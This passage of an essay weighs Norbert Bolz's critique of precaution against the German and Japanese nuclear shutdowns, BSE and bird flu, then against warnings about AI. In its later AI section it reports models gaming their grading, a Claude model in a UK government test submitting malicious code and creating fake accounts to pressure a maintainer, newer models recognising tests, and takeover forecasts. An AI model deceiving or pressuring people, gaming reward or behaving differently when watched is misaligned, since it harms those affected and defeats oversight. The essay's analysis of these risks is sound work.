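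These figures are less exact than they look. When the economists measured air pollution near the plants instead of calculating it from emissions, the cost of the deaths fell by half. The total cost also depends on valuing a life at $7.9 million, and a much lower official value of $3 million reduces it to $6.4 billion. In the journal version of the paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, well below their first estimate but still far more than the savings. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 premature deaths in all. At 1,100 deaths a year, the toll over fifteen years would be lower, at 16,500, and coal burning has declined since the period the economists studied.

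Defenders of the phase-out reply that it also sped up the growth of renewable energy. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* makes this case and adds that German demand helped make clean technology cheaper worldwide, so the closures may not have raised emissions. Jarvis and colleagues tested the domestic part of this argument and found that even if the closures had led Germany to produce 30 terawatt-hours more renewable electricity a year by 2017, the cost would have fallen only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They did not count the effect of cheaper solar panels in other countries, which could be large but is hard to attribute to the reactor closures.

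The phase-out thus fails both Steel's test and Bolz's. The evidence that coal smoke kills people is at least as good as the evidence that a German reactor might have melted down, and a cautious government could have closed the coal plants first.

Panic is a poor explanation for why Germans accepted this, since 81 per cent still favoured the phase-out in a survey four years after the accident. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) offers a more ordinary reason, that people tolerate scattered deaths more easily than a single disaster. Road accidents kill over 3,000 people a year in France but cause less emotion than plane crashes, which are much rarer. The sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele (2005) adds a political motive. People may also call a technology risky because they reject it and want a say in technical change.

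### Japan after Fukushima

The Japanese closures also led to deaths by making electricity more expensive, as power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) examined whether people died because they heated less. They used monthly records of prices, household spending on electricity, weather and deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Regional dependence on nuclear power had ranged from zero to 44 per cent, so prices rose by very different amounts and at different times. This allowed the economists to separate the effect of price from changes that affected the whole country, such as the shock of the disaster.

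A price rise of 10 per cent reduced electricity use by about 3 per cent. Freezing weather then killed more people than it had at lower prices. As expected, the researchers found no such effect at milder temperatures. The table lists their estimates alongside the deaths from the accident.

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity prices, 21 cities, 2011–2014 | 1,280 |
| Higher electricity prices, extrapolated to all of Japan | over 4,500 |
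| Evacuation, up to March 2015 | 1,232 |
| Radiation, projected total | 130 |

The conclusion that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country, since the 1,280 deaths estimated for the cities are slightly fewer than the evacuation and radiation deaths together. The cities hold 28 per cent of the population, and the economists assumed that people elsewhere face similar weather and respond in the same way. They also attributed the whole price rise to the shutdown. But prices also rose by 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, so more expensive oil probably accounts for some of the deaths.

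Bolz's case would be stronger if the economists counted the evacuation deaths as deaths from precaution rather than from the accident, since the evacuation was a precaution against radiation. Some of those who died might have lived if they had stayed where they were, though others might then have received dangerous doses.

He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found a related effect in summer. After the Japanese government urged people to save electricity, many used less air conditioning and more of them died, particularly on extremely hot days. In responding to a hazard they had good reason to fear, officials exposed people to another they had not considered.

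The precautionary principle's share of the blame for this is harder to determine. In their brief for the Cato Institute, Neidell and colleagues defined it strongly, as the rule that activities should not proceed until people fully understand the threats. In the journal article a year later, they quoted a milder definition that only permits protective measures. Under that definition, a government may close its reactors, or keep them open and build higher sea walls.

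### Mad cows and infected birds

That milder definition comes from a court case about BSE, or mad cow disease. The European Union banned exports of British beef in 1996, when scientists suspected that people could catch a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, ruling that institutions need not wait for the reality and seriousness of a health risk to become fully apparent before acting. The suspicion proved correct, and 178 people in Britain have died of the human form of the disease.

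Bolz writes that in 2001 only ten confirmed BSE cases caused a crisis in Germany that forced the health and agriculture ministers to resign. Ten was the count at the start. German officials had insisted that the country was free of the disease until they found the first infected native cow in November 2000. Large-scale testing then began and found 125 cases in 2001 alone and more than 400 over the years. The ministers resigned partly because the earlier assurances had been false. Bolz could fairly reply that no one is known to have caught the human form of the disease in Germany, but the testing and the ban on risky feed were meant to prevent such infections.

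Bolz also cites the bird flu outbreak of 2016. He complains that the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment recommended extensive hygiene rules although nobody anywhere was known to have caught the virus. That was true of the strain in question, H5N8, when he wrote it. In February 2021, four months after his book came out, Russia reported the first human infections, in seven poultry workers who did not fall seriously ill. The institute's advice was justified even without these cases, because a related strain, H5N1, had already killed more than 400 people, and washing one's hands and cooking chicken properly take little effort. Under the Commission's rule of proportionality, weak evidence can justify a measure that imposes little burden.

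### Whether Germans are more afraid

The best evidence for German Angst is a comparison of surveys by Jan Goebel and three co-authors (2015), which examined how people in Germany, Switzerland and Britain responded to Fukushima. Concern about the environment rose significantly among Germans, and more of them described themselves as very averse to risk. Support for the Greens grew across Germany, but in the other two countries it grew only among people who lived near a reactor. Bolz is right that this one accident frightened Germans more than some of their neighbours. But the concern declined after the government closed the oldest reactors, especially among people who lived close to them. This suggests that it was more a fear of reactors than a religious need.

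German fears also have historical causes that have little to do with technology. In *Republik der Angst*, a study of fear in West Germany, the historian Frank Biess (2019) connects the country's anxieties about the future with its memories of war and dictatorship. He begins with *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on a small town in the American Midwest, which reached German cinemas in late 1983 while the country was arguing over new NATO missiles. Germans watched it knowing that the missiles would be stationed in their country. But the film was American, and about 100 million Americans had seen it on television that November.

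## Warnings about artificial intelligence

Web searches found no statement by Bolz about artificial intelligence (AI) in books, columns or interviews. *Die Avantgarde der Angst* has a chapter on fear of technology and aversion to risk, but the examples of feared technologies in its opening chapter are nuclear power and genetic engineering. Anyone who uses his argument to criticize warnings about AI is therefore extending it, and he might reject the result.

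Bolz thinks people fear their radical dependence on technology even more than they fear any particular technology. This part of his argument fits AI well. Many people now give AI work that they used to think through themselves, so on his account their unease should grow.

### Religious language on both sides

In the essay *Maschinendämmerung* (2025), Hayner describes the debate about AI as a kind of gnosis, referring to the ancient sects that promised to save people from a corrupt world through secret knowledge. Participants in the debate predict either the world's destruction or its rescue. Hayner writes that AI's admirers and despisers try to outdo each other's prophecies, but both treat the machines as godlike.

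This supports Bolz's idea that religious needs survive in a secular society. But if those who promise salvation through AI sound as religious as those who fear it, nobody can judge from the tone which side is wrong. The philosopher Claudia Paganini even sees the new religion among AI's users. She argues that AI is becoming a deity, and she has received death threats for saying so, according to the interview *KI* (2026) on Wissenschaftskommunikation.de.

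Hayner also differs from Bolz in finding the fear partly justified. He follows Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who argued in the 1940s that thinking had hardened into an automatic process. Hayner thinks people sense what this calculating way of thinking has done to themselves and others, and fear that machines will treat them the same way. He calls the fear a realistic reflex of a society that already treats people as commodities. This is a claim about capitalism, and it leaves open whether an AI system could escape human control.

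Sarah Spiekermann, who heads an institute at Vienna's University of Economics and Business, complains in an interview with the Austrian news magazine profil (*… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert*, 2025) that none of the "gurus" predicting a superintelligence has explained what in their data points to one. She says some of them want publicity or money. Others, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, rely on a theory of the brain as a neural network that she considers partly refuted. Hardly any of the computer scientists she talks to believe that dead matter could come alive.

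Her demand for evidence is fair, but a machine can get out of control without being alive or conscious. In 1988 an American student released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines.

Spiekermann also says that language models can only associate and cannot think, and Hayner says that AI can never get beyond what already exists. Later results in mathematics count against both claims. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

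Spiekermann also uses the language of catastrophe, calling the collapse of education "apocalyptic". She recalls a round of oral exams in which 39 of 40 students could not answer a simple question about their textbook because they had prepared with AI against her instructions. Bolz's complaint about journalists who use "catastrophe" for every risk would apply to her as much as to Hinton, although what she describes has already happened.

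### The burden of proof

Bolz's complaint about a reversed burden of proof applies almost exactly to the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published it in October 2025. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that can far outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. They want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signers include Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

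This is the strong form of precaution, but the signers apply it to only one kind of system and not to existing AI. They also answer Bolz's question to Jonas about who should judge whether a line of research is legitimate. Scientists would judge the safety, and the public would decide whether it wants the technology. The public's decision matters even if the scientists are satisfied, because people who had no part in building a superintelligence would still have to live with it. They would face what Luhmann calls danger, as distinct from the risk its builders chose to take.

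Bolz's argument helps identify a weakness in the proposal. Scientists would have to agree on the safety of a machine that nobody is allowed to build. They could study less capable systems, but they would need to show that their findings apply to a much more capable one. If they can't, the ban becomes permanent, even if its supporters didn't intend that.

The ban must also meet Daniel Steel's test for precautions, which applies the same standard of evidence to the remedy as to the threat. A ban that careful developers obeyed and secretive ones ignored could make a disaster more likely. Its supporters therefore need a way to detect violations, but the statement, only a few lines long, does not include one.

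Two years earlier, the American investor Marc Andreessen had listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calling it "deeply immoral". He writes that it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power and would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. Bolz similarly describes research ethics as an attempt to forbid Prometheus to fetch the fire. Both men treat nuclear power as the main example of what fear destroys.

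Andreessen goes further than Bolz. He writes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This is as hostile to weighing risks against benefits as anything the warners have written. A regulator who delays a medicine for testing also lets some patients die, but nobody calls her a murderer, because the testing may save others. Andreessen's manifesto also reads like a creed, because many of its sentences begin with "We believe".

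### Builders who warn

Bolz distinguishes people who make things from people who warn about them, but many of the best-known people warning about AI helped to develop it. Geoffrey Hinton helped to invent the methods behind today's systems and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about their dangers. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Bolz, by contrast, approvingly quotes the sociologist Arnold Gehlen's remark that inventions are incapable of guilt.

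In a speech in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He bases his warning on a mechanism that other researchers can examine, so it is not fear communication in Bolz's sense.

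Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also acted on his warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision.

These people undermine the idea that warners shrink from technology because they don't understand it. They are also involved in the way that Bolz's makers consider necessary for judging a risk.

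A more cynical explanation is that a company calling its product a possible threat to humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Strict rules may suit it too, if smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. Spiekermann suspects such motives and says that any publicity is good publicity. In Übermedien's *Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten* (2026) ("Of course we can stop it"), a podcast on media criticism, the journalist Eva Wolfangel complains that reports on the AI apocalypse keep spreading the companies' narratives and favour dystopias. Bolz's remark about the apocalypse as a commodity fits these warnings, though some of them now come from the technology industry itself.

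The suspicion has some support. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), The Next Web reported that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

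But neither a company's motive nor a religious origin determines whether a warning is true. The company's motive is still a good reason to look for confirmation from people who earn nothing from the product. Hinton, for example, left Google before he began to campaign.

### Whether Germans lead

Bolz asks mockingly whether Germans alone can read the writing on the wall. Germans are less worried about AI than the label "avant-garde of fear" would suggest. In *How People Around the World View AI*, a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), about three in ten Germans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34 per cent. Americans and Italians were the most concerned, at half, and South Koreans the least, at 16 per cent.

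Pew asked about everyday use of AI, not catastrophe, so a German who is relaxed about chatbots may still fear a superintelligence. Even so, these figures offer little evidence of German Angst.

German politicians have not led the resistance either. The push for precaution came from elsewhere in Europe, and the German government tried to weaken it. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI law, Reuters reported that the German, French and Italian governments had agreed to oppose binding rules for the large models that underlie many AI products, preferring codes of conduct.

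Uncontrollable AI became a subject of serious debate largely through American companies and researchers, but some people in Germany have also warned about it. One of them, Karl von Wendt, who writes science fiction as Karl Olsberg, discussed in an interview with Reinhard Heil the possibility that such AI could endanger all of humanity.

Germans invest less in new technology companies than Americans do, but fear may not be the reason. In the Goethe-Institut's *Fear of Technology*, the philosopher of technology Christian Vater attributes the difference to how start-ups are financed. American funds finance ten young firms and expect one of them to earn enough to pay for the rest. In Germany, the first money usually comes from savings banks and cooperative banks, which avoid such bets because they manage their communities' money. Vater expects this to change as universities begin to fund start-ups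 themselves.

Fear of AI has also reached China, which Bolz's theory does not cover. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Bolz traces the fear of technology to the guilty conscience of the affluent West, which can hardly explain why *Qiushi* printed the warning. The party may have political reasons, such as a wish to influence international rules.

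### Whether the warners refuse to calculate

Bolz writes that "catastrophe" means "I don't want to calculate", but many people who warn about AI constantly calculate probabilities. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

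Such numbers make it possible to weigh a delay as Bolz would want. If superhuman AI ended all death on the day it arrived, an assumption very generous to its makers, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, the number of people who now die each year. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If that chance is 10 per cent, the extra year of safety work would have to remove about a thirteenth of it. If it is 1 per cent, the year would have to remove three-quarters.

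A calm person could do this sum and favour delay, but the result depends heavily on two guesses, the size of the danger and the effect of waiting. Nobody has measured either, and waiting could even increase the danger if less careful developers used the time to catch up.

The forecasts are weak in other ways. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from decades of operation, but there is no such record for superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. All the forecasters in its November update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Before that, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arrival before 2029. People should revise forecasts when the evidence changes, but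 a forecast that moves this far may move again. The figure of 35 to 65 per cent also concerns only what AI will be able to do. Predicting a catastrophe requires a further guess about whether people will keep control.

Long-range forecasts about computers have sometimes been right about what would happen but wrong about when. Hayner quotes a 1965 *Der Spiegel* article that predicted computers would write poems and novels, compose sonatas, translate from Chinese, play chess and converse with scientists. Computers now do all of this, but a reader who prepared for it in 1966 would have been decades too early.

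Tests of existing models provide firmer evidence than forecasts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking task. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the case, in which the institute found no resulting harm. The model attacked just as often when the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

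*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the case cannot show how often the model would behave like this in ordinary use. It also does not show that a model could overpower anyone. But it partly answers Spiekermann's question about evidence, because researchers observed a system deceiving people to complete a task.

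The incident also supports Bolz's makers up to a point. The failure was small, people learned from it, and newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which is how engineers are supposed to make a technology safe. But the newer models also stated more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, a good result reveals little about how it will behave outside the test. Reactors don't pose this problem, because they don't run better when inspectors are present. Learning by trial is the makers' best argument, but it works only if the trial resembles the real case.

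### Simanowski's case for restraint

In *Fortschrittsfalle KI* (2026), Simanowski, a literary and media scholar from Berlin, argues for restraint without relying on a forecast. He quotes Anders and writes in his tradition. His conclusion is also close to that of Jonas, although he does not mention Jonas.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that nobody can make technology safe in a laboratory, because only wide use shows what it can do and which uses people do not want. The makers Bolz describes say the same. Simanowski responds by citing the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who insisted in 1991 that inventors must not turn the world into their "private test laboratory".

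Defenders of AI like to point to Florence, where people began the cathedral in 1296 without knowing how to build its dome. Their successors worked it out a century later. Simanowski asks in reply whether anyone would board an aircraft before someone had invented a way to land it.

The two images differ in what happens if no solution is found. The Florentines could have stopped building at any time and been left with a hole in the cathedral's roof, but the aircraft's passengers cannot get off. Today's chatbots are more like the cathedral, since a company can withdraw a faulty one. A system that could resist being switched off would be like the aircraft, and the argument from ruin would apply to it.

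Simanowski therefore suggests that people test whether they are still in charge of technology by voluntarily limiting themselves to AI as a tool and giving up the attempt to build an autonomous general intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had called for such a limit in late 2024. Bolz would call it a taboo, and he describes the step from risk to taboo as a return to magic. But this taboo has a stated reason and would leave most of the technology's benefits in place. For example, an AI tool can help find a new drug without pursuing goals of its own.

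The promised benefits could still tempt people to cross the line. In an earlier Blätter article (2023), Simanowski noted that advocates expect AI to help fight climate change and cancer, and asked who would want to oppose such promises. A developer who presents superintelligence as a rescue is invoking Jonas's exception for warding off the greatest evil. That exception applies only if nothing less dangerous would work, and researchers have other methods for tackling cancer and climate change, including AI tools.

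The limit is hard to apply because companies already sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and there is no obvious point at which a capable agent stops being a tool. Any country that accepted the limit would also have to trust the others to do the same.

Simanowski doubts that people will manage it. He quotes Anders's remark that our devices are "preliminary decisions", made before we get a say, and adds the proverb that anyone with a hammer looks for nails. His example is a research proposal to answer hateful comments on social media with automatic replies from AI accounts that pose as concerned citizens. The replies might be polite and correct, but once people suspect every objection of coming from a machine, they have no reason to listen to objections.

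In *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the philosopher Armin Grunwald finds the same concern in Jonas, who thought the greatest ethical problem of progress came from technology that works. Grunwald expects AI to gradually affect democracy, social cohesion, the labour market and how people see themselves, and most of these effects are hard to measure. Bolz's demand for calculation is difficult to meet here because the harm doesn't take the form of accidents that can be counted.

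As a remedy, Simanowski wants "teachers without fear" who bring language models into the classroom, compare their answers and let pupils work out why a model recommends a cosmetics set for girls and an experiment kit for boys. Spiekermann, who dismisses the idea of an apocalypse, sees no way to stop students from using AI without strict prohibitions and penalties.
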